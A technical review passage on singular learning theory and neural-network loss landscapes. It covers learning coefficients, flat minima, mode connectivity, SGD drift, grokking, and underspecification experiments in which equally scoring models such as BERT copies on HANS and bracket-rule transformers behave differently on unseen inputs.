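If the two solutions had exactly the same loss, the odds in favour of the simple one would grow as n²⁰, and more data of the same kind would never reverse them. This preference does not depend on what either solution does on out-of-distribution inputs. If λ is also equal, as it is along the line of the two-weight model, the leading terms give no preference, and the prior determines which solution is favoured.

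The exact figure of 19,800 depends on the neglected terms. A difference of 1 in multiplicity would move the crossover by only about 250 examples. The bounded terms can matter more, because they include the constant c in the volume law. If the low-loss region is ten times narrower in 43 directions around the complex solution than around the simple one, with the exponents unchanged, the complex solution's free energy rises by about 100 and the crossover moves to about 30,700. Lowering it by 100 instead moves the crossover to about 8,000. Random variation in the training loss also shifts the crossover. If the complex solution is exactly right and the noise is Gaussian, the total loss difference at the crossover has a standard deviation of about 20, which corresponds to a shift of about 2,200 examples in either direction.

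The theorem behind the expansion also assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the weights lie in a bounded region, and the prior is positive at the optimal weights. The log-likelihood must be an analytic function of the weights, meaning it equals its Taylor series near each point. Tanh networks satisfy this condition, but ReLU networks have corners and need separate treatment. The local version also requires the chosen solution to be at least as degenerate as any other minimum in its neighbourhood.

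A further condition, relatively finite variance, requires all optimal weights to make the same predictions on the training distribution. It also requires the average squared log-ratio between the optimal predictions and any other weights' predictions to be at most a constant times the average log-ratio. Both requirements hold if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

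The condition on the prior also excludes a standard choice, Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix and is therefore zero at the degenerate weights. Watanabe notes that with this prior λ is at least d/2 in singular models, so the advantage of degeneracy disappears.

### Expected error on new examples

A Bayesian model predicts the next example by averaging over its posterior. On average, the loss on that example equals the rise in free energy from n examples to n + 1. The λ·ln n term rises by λ·(ln(n + 1) − ln n), which is about λ/n. So the expected loss on a new example from the training distribution is

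L(w₀) + λ/n,

plus terms smaller than 1/n. For a regular model the excess is d/(2n). A model with a million weights and λ = 1,000 would eventually have the same expected excess as a regular model with 2,000 weights.

This result depends on averaging over the posterior. If training instead picks the single best-fitting setting, then under some further conditions the excess is 1/(2n) times the largest squared random fluctuation anywhere on the minimum-loss set. AIC accepted useless neurons because this kind of training finds the largest fluctuation. Watanabe's replacement for AIC, called WAIC, adds to the training loss the posterior variance of each example's log-likelihood, averaged over the examples. Its expected value matches the expected loss on new examples up to terms smaller than 1/n, whether or not the model is singular. On datasets where WAIC is unusually low, however, the loss on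 new examples tends to be unusually high.

The result applies only to new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data. In the two-weight model with Gaussian noise of variance 1, λ is 1/2, so the expected excess loss after 1,000 examples is about 0.0005. But the output on the input (1, −1), which that distribution does not produce, still has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

### Known values

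Calculating λ exactly is hard, and nobody has done it for a modern language model. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) lists the neural networks for which λ has been found or bounded. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found λ for reduced-rank regression, where a model multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. Aoyagi later extended this to deep linear networks, which multiply by any number of matrices, and also analyzed several kinds of network with one hidden layer, including ReLU networks.

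A deep linear network can only compute what a single matrix could, but its loss landscape is quite different. Take 10 inputs, 10 outputs and hidden layers of width 10, and suppose the true matrix has rank 2, so that the output depends on only two combinations of the inputs. Aoyagi's formula gives:

| Matrices | Weights | Half the number of weights | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 42 |
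| 3 | 300 | 150 | 39.5 |
| 8 | 800 | 400 | 36 |

Adding weights makes λ smaller, but beyond eight matrices it stays at 36. Lau and colleagues evaluated the formula for random networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and found that λ also tended to fall with depth. The decrease depends on the true matrix having low rank. If it has rank 10, λ is 50 at every depth.

For networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation function, Kurumadani derives an upper bound on λ that holds at certain singular points. An earlier formula covered only the non-singular points of the minimum-loss set and sometimes gave values far above the known ones. The new bound can be described as a shopping problem. The incoming weights of the spare neurons supply the budget, their outgoing weights set the number of items wanted, and the Taylor series of the activation function sets the prices. The number of items the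 budget buys, starting with the cheapest and allowing fractions, is an upper bound on the spare neurons' contribution to 2λ.

A network of 100 tanh neurons with one input, one output and no biases has a λ of at most 5 when the true function is zero. The Taylor series of tanh contains only odd powers, and the first ten exponents, 1 + 3 + … + 19, add up to 100, the number of neurons. The bound is half the number of exponents in that sum. With a single input it equals the known exact value, but with two or more inputs the true value can be lower. The network has 200 weights, and a regular model of that size would have λ = 100. The network's λ is much lower because, when the incoming weights are small, the higher powers in the output nearly vanish by themselves, and only a few combinations of weights need to cancel. Where the outgoing weights are all zero but the incoming ones are all clearly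 different, the local value of λ is 50.

Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symmetries and Singularities* that a finite symmetry multiplies the integral in the free energy by a constant without changing λ. The 3.7 billion equivalent settings of a ten-neuron tanh network therefore lower its free energy by about 22, regardless of the amount of data.

Continuous symmetries lower λ. Varadarajan and colleagues study the query and key weights of an attention head while the rest of the network stays fixed. If token vectors have length d and the head has dimension k, there are 2dk such weights, and the freedom to move an invertible matrix between queries and keys removes k² directions. When the product of the two weight matrices has rank k, the local value is λ = (2dk − k²)/2, provided that every change in the product affects the attention pattern on some input. For d = 512 and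 k = 64 this is 30,720, which is 6% below half the number of weights. If the task needs a product of rank 8, the formula for reduced-rank regression gives 17,784. So in this example the degeneracy comes mostly from the simplicity of the task rather than from the symmetry, which is always present.

### The objection that redundant weights explain nothing

In 2023 forum discussions, critics objected that other theories had never counted redundant weights. The standard theory of classification measures a set of functions by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that functions in the set can label in every possible way. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* describes VC dimension as a notion of simplicity for sets of classifiers. Two weight settings that compute the same function count once, so redundancy cannot inflate the VC dimension. On this view, singularities are a problem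 for BIC but of no special interest for explaining why networks generalise.

Defenders replied that VC dimension explains too little. Its guarantee must hold for every data distribution, and deep networks can often fit training sets with random labels. A network that can fit any labelling of n points has a VC dimension of at least n, which makes the guarantee useless. By contrast, λ is defined for a particular data distribution, and the LLC for a particular solution.

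The four linear networks in the table are a useful test of this dispute because they can represent exactly the same functions. Any measure that depends only on the set of functions is therefore equal for all four. But with 10,000 examples and a true matrix of rank 2, the leading term of their expected Bayesian error falls from 0.005 with one matrix to 0.0036 with eight, so the set of functions is not enough to predict the error. A single matrix would, however, give the same predictions with a prior that favoured low rank in the same way. Redundant weights matter here because they determine how the prior over weights spreads over functions.

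Erdil reached a similar view in *My impression of singular learning theory*. If weights have finite precision, there are finitely many settings of them. A random search weighted by loss is more likely to find a function if more settings compute it, and simple functions tend to have more settings because they leave more of the weights free. This argument needs no algebraic geometry, and Erdil asked what singularities add. One commenter replied that defining λ by volume is essentially the same idea, and that resolution of singularities is needed only to calculate λ. Another noted that the basic idea goes back to the 1990s, and that the new content is the claim that singular points dominate as data accumulates.

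A third commenter offered the model a·b·x with a target of zero, which fits perfectly wherever a or b is zero. Counting settings per function does not distinguish between the points on these two axes, because they all give the same function, while Watanabe's theory favours the point where the axes cross. Erdil accepted that the crossing dominates in the limit but asked why anyone would need to know which weights are likely, rather than which functions. Erdil is right about the outputs of a finished network, but the choice of weights matters if someone trains or modifies the network afterwards.

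This example also approaches the limit very slowly. With a million examples, a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1, and a tolerance of 1/n, about 42% of the low-loss weights are within 0.1 of the crossing in both coordinates. Reaching 90% takes roughly 10³⁹ examples, because the crossing's advantage is only logarithmic. A cusp, or a spare neuron in a wide network, can have a lower exponent and so a larger advantage.

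Skalse made a more general criticism in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, which denies that the theory explains generalisation in neural networks. Foré replied that the λ/n result is about generalisation and holds for models far beyond binary classification. This is correct for Bayesian inference on the training distribution, but the result doesn't explain why λ should be small for the functions that people want networks to learn.

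Lau and colleagues agree with Skalse that explaining a network's preference for simple functions by its preference for low λ is a tautology, and they give an example in which the more complex function has the lower λ. A model with one weight w between 0 and 1 computes w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. When f₁ is the truth, the loss near w = 1 rises quadratically, so λ is 1/2. When f₂ is the truth, the loss near w = 0 rises like w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16. The model is strongly biased towards the lookup table, although any ordinary description of the table is far longer than one of the identity. Lau and colleagues find the example contrived, because the weights of a real network work more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. They suspect that λ tracks a more general kind of simplicity in neural networks, but leave the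 question for future work. In the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, one defender of the theory also granted that several points still needed a satisfactory mathematical treatment.

The two sides also disagree about whether real datasets are large enough for the theory's formulas to apply. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the expansion is exact in the limit but argues that in a network with many weights the error at a finite n could be enormous, perhaps exponential in the number of weights. It also objects that the formulas need the singularity to be exact. The loss w⁴ + 0.0001·w², for example, has positive curvature at its minimum, so its exact λ is 1/2. But the quadratic term matters only when w is below about 0.01, where the loss is around 0.00000001, so up to roughly 100 million examples the posterior behaves as though λ were 1/4.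 A large network may have many such near-singularities at different scales, and the exact λ does not show which matter for a given amount of data.

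## From 2016: Flat directions in deep networks and movement along them

Watanabe's formulas give exact results for networks simple enough to analyse by hand. Deep learning researchers studied the same subject by measuring trained networks. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) trained small networks with gradient descent and computed the full Hessian. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, so they show how many directions are flat.

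Some of these networks classified 1,000 images of handwritten digits. A network with k hidden neurons had 795k + 10 weights. After training, most eigenvalues were close to zero, and a few large positive ones stood apart. Adding neurons only increased the number of eigenvalues near zero. In a simpler task, networks with 18 to 434 weights had to separate two clouds of points. Here two eigenvalues stood apart from the rest, and they grew when the clouds overlapped more. The steep directions therefore seemed to depend on the data, and the number of flat directions seemed to depend on the size of the network.

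However, training had stopped where the gradient was small but not zero, and some eigenvalues were slightly negative, so the points it reached were not exact minima. The networks were also tiny. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) objected that they had only thousands of weights, when image classifiers of the time had tens of millions. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) introduced a tool for estimating the spectrum at that larger scale. The paper argues that the many tiny eigenvalues together make up a substantial part of the Hessian's total magnitude, so they are not all negligible.

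### Counting the free directions

Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, calculated how many flat directions to expect at zero loss. Suppose a network with smooth activation functions has n weights and one output, and trains on d examples, with n greater than d. Fitting each example exactly puts one equation on the weights, which normally removes one dimension, so fitting all d examples should leave n − d dimensions. The equations might not be independent, but Cooper proved that an arbitrarily small change to the targets makes them so. The set of weights with zero loss is then either empty or a smooth surface of dimension n − d, where the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero eigenvalues. With several outputs, each example gives one equation per output.

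Solutions are certain to exist if the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples and the activation is a suitably smoothed ReLU. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) predicts that they also exist in much narrower networks.

A network with ten inputs, one output and a single hidden layer of 100 tanh neurons has 1,201 weights. If it fits 1,000 examples perfectly, its minimum-loss set normally has 201 dimensions. If it is also irreducible, Sussmann's theorem implies that only swaps and sign flips of its neurons preserve its function, and these lead to separate points in weight space. So every small movement within the 201-dimensional set changes the output on some input outside the training set.

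This dimension count applies to a finite training set. Each new example normally removes another dimension, and once there are more equations than weights, the argument gives no free directions. Language models usually have more equations than weights if each token they learn to predict counts as an example. Any degeneracy they have must then come from symmetries or from a task that needs less than their full capacity.

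### Low-loss paths between trained networks

If the minimum-loss set is a large surface, two networks trained from different random starts might lie on the same piece of it. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) suggested that describing them as being in separate basins could therefore be misleading. But moving in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's raises the error sharply. VGG-16, an image classifier, gets about 7% of test images wrong on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes. On the straight line between two trained copies, the error rises to 90%, the same as random guessing.

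Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, avoided the barrier by training a path between the two networks. The path has a single bend, which starts at the midpoint between them. Each training step picks a random point on the path, computes the gradient of the loss there, and uses it to move the bend while the ends stay fixed. For the VGG-16 pair, the highest test error was 7.28% along the trained path and 7.01% along a smooth curve trained the same way. There are many such paths. Two runs with different random seeds put their bends 29.6 apart, compared with a distance of 50 between the two networks.

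Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently got the same result with a method from chemistry. They treated the path as a chain of points and moved each point downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that it could not slide back towards either end. Where the loss still bulged between two points, they added more. They connected ten trained networks for each architecture, and these are some of their averages:

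| Network and dataset | Training loss at the ends | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the ends | Highest test error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small one-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-40-12, CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

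The loss on these paths is nearly but not exactly constant. In the last row it rises sevenfold, though it stays far below an untrained network's loss of 4.6 on that dataset. The figures are upper limits, since a better search might find a path with lower loss.

The networks on a path do not all compute the same function. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of 50 networks spaced along one path and got a test error of 21.03%, against 22.0% when they averaged only the two end networks. Averaging helps only when networks make different mistakes. Test error can also vary widely among networks that classify the whole training set correctly. In another experiment, every network they checked on one bent path did so, but the test error peaked at 10.38%, against about 4.5% at the ends. On a smooth curve between the same two networks, it peaked at 4.83%.

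Draxler and colleagues suggest that spare capacity explains these paths. In their example, two neurons solve XOR, and a third stands in for one of them while the two trade places. This resembles Farrugia-Roberts's moves with a blank neuron. Spare capacity explains how a network can reach a rearranged copy of itself, but it does not explain why paths also exist between networks that make different mistakes.

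### The dispute over flat minima

In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that a wide, flat minimum should generalise better than a narrow, sharp one. If small errors in the weights barely change the loss, the weights can be described with fewer bits, which suggests less overfitting. Keskar and colleagues revived the idea twenty years later, with evidence that training on large batches of examples leads to sharper minima that do worse on test data.

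In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed that the usual definitions of flatness are unreliable for ReLU networks, because rescaling the weights can change the measured flatness without changing the function. The same problem occurs in the model that outputs a·b·x. When its target is x, the loss (ab − 1)² is zero along the curve ab = 1. At each point on the curve, one eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero and the other is 2(a² + b²). The nonzero eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1), about 32 at (4, 1/4) and about 20,000 at (100, 0.01), although all three settings compute the same function.

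The volume of the low-loss region doesn't distinguish flat minima from sharp ones. The region around ab = 1 has infinite area, and Dinh and colleagues prove that the same holds for every nontrivial minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so all of these minima are equally flat by this measure. Another definition uses the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. Rescaling can make a minimum sharp by this definition, because it can shrink one layer's weights until a short step sets them all to zero. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar argument against a version that uses only a random subset of directions.

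They accepted that, among the minima that training finds, those that generalise well tend to be flatter, but they objected to flatness as the explanation. A defender of that explanation can fairly reply that training rarely ends at a point like (100, 0.01). *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) takes roughly this position. It confirms that rescaling can make a deep linear network arbitrarily sharp, but argues that training favours flat solutions anyway.

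Rescaling leaves some measures unchanged. At a minimum of the loss, it multiplies the Hessian on both sides by the same invertible matrix, so the numbers of positive and zero eigenvalues stay the same. The learning coefficient λ also stays the same. One can correct other measures for the size of the weights. For example, the curvature in the direction of a is 2b², and multiplying it by a² gives 2 everywhere on the curve. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, note that these corrections tend to handle only limited changes, such as rescaling whole layers.

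But even a measure that rescaling doesn't change may not predict behaviour on new inputs. The two-weight model has the same Hessian and the same λ everywhere on its line, but its output on (1, −1) can be any number.

Ordinary sharpness matters for training because gradient descent is stable at a minimum only if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. This limit is 0.5 at (1, 1) and 0.06 at (4, 1/4).

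### Why the weights keep moving

Gradient descent alone would stop at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Ordinary training adds other forces, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step. At (4, 1/4), weight decay takes sixteen times as much from a as from b. The product ab falls slightly below 1, and the gradient step that raises it again changes b sixteen times as much as a. So a falls, b rises, and the model moves along the curve towards (1, 1).

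The table shows this movement for a step size of 0.01 and a decay of 0.01% per step. The last column shows the two-weight model trained the same way, starting from (5, −4).

| Steps | (a, b) in the product model | Largest eigenvalue there | Two-weight model's output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0.25) | 32.1 | 9 |
| 5,000 | (2.46, 0.41) | 12.4 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | (1.60, 0.62) | 5.9 | 3.3 |
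| 20,000 | (1.07, 0.93) | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 30,000 | (1.01, 0.99) | 4.0 | 0.4 |

The training loss never exceeds 0.00003 in either model. In the product model, weight decay shrinks the output by about half a percent but otherwise preserves the function. In the two-weight model, it changes the function, reducing the output on (1, −1) from 9 to almost zero.

The product model's hidden signal a·x shrinks to about a quarter of its size while the output stays the same. Neuroscientists call a similar effect in brains representational drift, in which neurons gradually change their responses to the same stimulus while the animal performs as well as before.

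Noise can also move the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples. If the network can fit every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero on the minimum-loss set, so this noise disappears there. It persists if the targets are noisy. Suppose each step randomly raises or lowers the product model's target of 1 by 0.5. A step of size η then multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − 4η²r², where r is the difference between ab and the noisy target.

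Without label noise, r goes to zero and a² − b² stops changing, so the model stays where it first reached the curve. With label noise, r² averages at least 0.25, so at a step size of 0.01, a² − b² halves in somewhat under 7,000 steps and the model again drifts towards (1, 1). After a disturbance, the model returns to the curve much faster than it drifts along it, because the gap closes by 4% per step near (1, 1) and by more elsewhere. If the step size is ten times smaller, the return takes about ten times as many steps and the drift about a hundred times as many.

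Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, explain this separation of speeds for general losses. The noise pushes the weights off the minimum-loss set and the gradient pulls them back, so they jitter around it at a distance proportional to √η. This jitter settles into a steady pattern within about 1/η steps. It averages to zero, so to leading order the gradient does too. The next term in the gradient's expansion depends on the square of the displacement, whose average is proportional to η. Part of this term points along the set and, multiplied by the step size, moves the weights by about η² per step. Nothing pushes back in that direction, so the movement accumulates, and after about 1/η² steps the weights have moved a distance that does not depend on η.

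Label noise causes drift towards a lower trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues). On the curve ab = 1, the trace is 2(a² + b²), which is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). In the two-weight model, the trace is 4 everywhere on the line, so label noise causes no drift. Weight decay would eventually correct the output of 9 on the input (1, −1), but label noise would not.

Li and colleagues also analyse a case where the drift improves predictions. In an overparameterised linear model with d inputs, only κ of which matter, SGD with label noise needs a number of examples proportional to κ·ln d, while gradient descent from a certain kind of starting point needs a number proportional to d. With 10,000 inputs of which 10 matter, κ·ln d is about 92. Both methods can fit the training data perfectly, but only SGD with label noise then keeps moving, towards solutions that ignore the irrelevant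 inputs.

The theorem describes the limit of very small steps. It assumes that the minimum-loss set is smooth and has the same number of flat directions everywhere, so it does not cover singular points such as crossings. The preference for low curvature comes from the label noise. Ziyin reports that in deep linear networks, SGD can make the solution either flatter or sharper, depending on the noise and the starting point.

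### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on held-out data for a long time, and then abruptly improves on it. The standard example is modular addition, where the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by p. It trains on some of the p² possible pairs and is tested on the rest. Cullen and colleagues review earlier work on what happens inside the network. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer after grokking and found a circuit that does the addition with waves of different frequencies. Others explain the delay by a change in how the network learns. At first, the output weights memorise the examples using hidden neurons that are still almost random, and only much later do the hidden neurons learn features that suit the task.

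Cullen and colleagues treat grokking as selection between regions of weight space that all have nearly zero training loss. They hypothesise that the generalising region has a lower local learning coefficient (LLC) than the memorising one, so the posterior puts more probability on it. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons, each squaring its input, on addition modulo 53, and estimated the LLC from the training data alone. Averaged over 100 runs, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell. During the fall, training accuracy hardly changed, while accuracy on the held-out pairs climbed steeply.

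The paper also derives formulas for the LLC, but these do not establish that the memorising region has the higher value. For this network, they give at most 27,136 for memorisation and 80,896 for the final solution, the reverse of the hypothesised order. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the first treats the incoming weights as frozen. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the second would also be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer neurons. In their experiments, though, the final LLC kept growing in proportion to the number of neurons, so wider networks were not just narrow solutions with blank neurons added. The evidence for the hypothesis is therefore the measured curve. Cullen and colleagues also say that their theory concerns which region the posterior prefers, and does not explain when SGD moves from one to the other. They leave transformers to future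 work.

Grokking changes the network's function, since its answers to held-out pairs change. The loss on the training set stays nearly constant, while the loss over all pairs falls. A larger training set would therefore have revealed the memorising solution's errors straight away, unlike in the two-weight model.

After the networks had grokked, the LLC kept falling until it levelled off, while the trace of the Hessian, which had until then risen and fallen with the LLC, began to rise. Cullen and colleagues think weight decay was simplifying the network's internal representation and making the loss steeper in the directions that still mattered. The 2,809 pairs are all the inputs this task has, so if accuracy had reached 100% on both the training and the held-out pairs, the network's answers did not change during this last phase.

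## From 2019: Models with equal scores that behave differently on new inputs

A researcher can check a modular-addition network's answer to every possible input, but nobody can do that for a network that takes sentences or photographs as input. Researchers usually score these networks instead on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, and people tend to treat two networks with the same score as interchangeable. From 2019 onwards, several groups trained the same network many times, found that the copies had nearly equal scores, and tested them on kinds of input that the training data rarely or never contained.

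### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further, in 100 separate runs on MNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Every run started from the same BERT weights and used the same examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

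All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples. A model can do well on MNLI by answering "implies" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. McCoy and colleagues therefore also tested the models on HANS, a diagnostic set that includes sentence pairs where this shortcut fails. In the pairs below, the first sentence never implies the second. Guessing would score 50%, and a model that always used the shortcut would score 0%.

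| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
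| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The random choices had a large effect on four of these five constructions and almost none on the passive sentences, which every model got wrong. The models were reasonably consistent on the other five of HANS's six main categories of examples.

These models compute different functions, and they differ on ordinary inputs too. On average, two of them disagreed on about 6.9% of the MNLI examples. If two models have the same true accuracy but disagree that often, the random choice of 9,815 test examples gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of up to about 0.27 percentage points. The best and worst of 100 such models could then easily score almost a point apart, so chance could explain most of the observed 1.2-point gap.

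However, equal scores are not guaranteed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each on a different language task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but only an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test examples. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs really did differ in quality.

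McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the loss has many local minima that are equally attractive to training, and that the starting weights and the order of examples determine which one a run reaches, but they did not examine the loss landscape. A single connected set of minimum-loss weights would explain the scores just as well, because runs could stop at different points in it.

### Underspecification

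D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This causes trouble when those models behave differently on data from other distributions. The paper's simplest example is a set of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which describes the two-weight model exactly.

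They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which relying on the wrong cue lowers the training loss. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Suppose that in the two-weight model x₁ is the shape of a lesion and x₂ is the ink mark. If the mark matched the diagnosis more often than the shape did, reaching the lowest loss would require using the mark, and every run would learn to rely on it. If the two cues always agree, separate runs can learn to rely on different cues. One can therefore detect underspecification by training several copies and checking whether they differ from each other on new inputs, not just whether they all do worse.

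D'Amour and colleagues did this with image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50 from 50 random starting points on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection, and fine-tuned it 30 times. They tested both networks on distorted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across the trained copies of each network in brackets.

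| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than ten times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. That is much less than the variation on HANS, and the copies hardly differed on images with altered brightness. A copy's ImageNet score was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the distorted images. Accuracy also doesn't capture all of the variation. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers to 51% of the ObjectNet images, although their accuracy was almost the same. The two copies must have been wrong in different ways on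 many of these images.

Their medical case was a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They made ten copies that differed only in the random starting point of fine-tuning, and tested them on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data. They measured performance as the probability that a model ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. This probability varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images doesn't fully explain the difference. Two copies gave about equally reliable probabilities on four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. With ten models and 287 images, the test shows that the problem can occur in such a system, but not how large it usually is. A similar test on skin photographs gave even weaker evidence, because sampling noise could explain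 most of the differences between skin types.

McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT and suspected that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models' scores on this task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. But when the sentences mentioned professions, the correlation between a model's gender associations and the share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Both pretraining and fine-tuning contributed to the spread.

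### Brackets: counting or nesting

The models in all these experiments use cues that nobody has fully identified, but *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with two competing rules that can be written down in advance. Small transformers read a string of brackets and answer true or false. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

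The training data contain only strings on which the two rules agree. Half satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither, so either rule gives perfect results. The omitted strings have equal counts but wrong nesting, and they are not rare. There are 184,756 strings of length 20 with equal counts, and only 16,796 of them nest properly. A third rule, which looks only at the first symbol, also turned out to matter:

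| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | true | Kind included |
| `((()` | false | false | true | Kind included |
| `))()` | false | false | false | Kind included |
| `())(` | true | false | true | Kind omitted |
| `)(()` | true | false | false | Kind omitted |

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer, using three strengths of weight decay. For each combination of these settings, they used five sets of starting weights and three data orders. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind as the training strings. They then tested the models on 1,000 omitted strings and counted "false" as the right answer, so a pure nesting model scores 100% and a pure counting model scores 0%.

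Sixty-six models scored exactly 0%. Twenty-eight scored at least 90%, but only three of them reached 100%. Li and colleagues conclude that models fall into distinct groups that follow systematic rules. The groups are visible in their plots, but many models lie between them, especially three-layer ones. Only 53% of the models settled at a score of at most 20% or at least 80% and stayed there for the rest of training. These results better support the claim that many runs approach one of the two rules than the claim that every run adopts one.

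The first-symbol rule appeared in 18 of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay. These 18 scored about 55%, because about 55% of the test strings began with a closing bracket. They cannot have used the rule on ordinary strings, where it misclassifies half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it on the training strings but not on others. If so, knowing which rule a model uses on familiar inputs is not always enough to predict its behaviour on new ones.

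Several choices shifted the proportions:

- **Depth:** One-layer models never learned to nest. Two-layer models mostly leaned towards nesting, and three-layer models varied the most.
- **Weight decay:** It pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards counting, but two-layer models towards nesting.
- **Number of heads:** This had no significant effect.
- **Random choices:** Starting weights and data order mattered about equally. In the most extreme cases, changing just one of them moved the score by more than 90 points.

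The effect of weight decay is hard to reconcile with the idea that one rule is simpler for every network and that a preference for simplicity selects it. Which rule is easier to represent seems to depend on the network.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained 100 new three-layer models on the original kind of data, before altering the data to steer models towards one rule. Most of the 100 learned the counting rule and some learned the nesting rule, and the mean score across all 100 on the omitted strings was 31%. The two rules are different functions, so replacing a counting solution with a nesting one changes the function, though it may preserve the training loss. Equal accuracy does not guarantee equal loss, since two models can give the same answers with different confidence.

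### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues looked for a way to tell which rule a model had learned without showing it any of the omitted strings. The model gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so they measured how much attention each head gives from that marker to each earlier bracket. They called a position a violation if, up to that point, the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones. Some heads gave every violation more attention than every other position, or gave every violation less. They called a head hierarchical if one of these patterns held on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both kinds of position.

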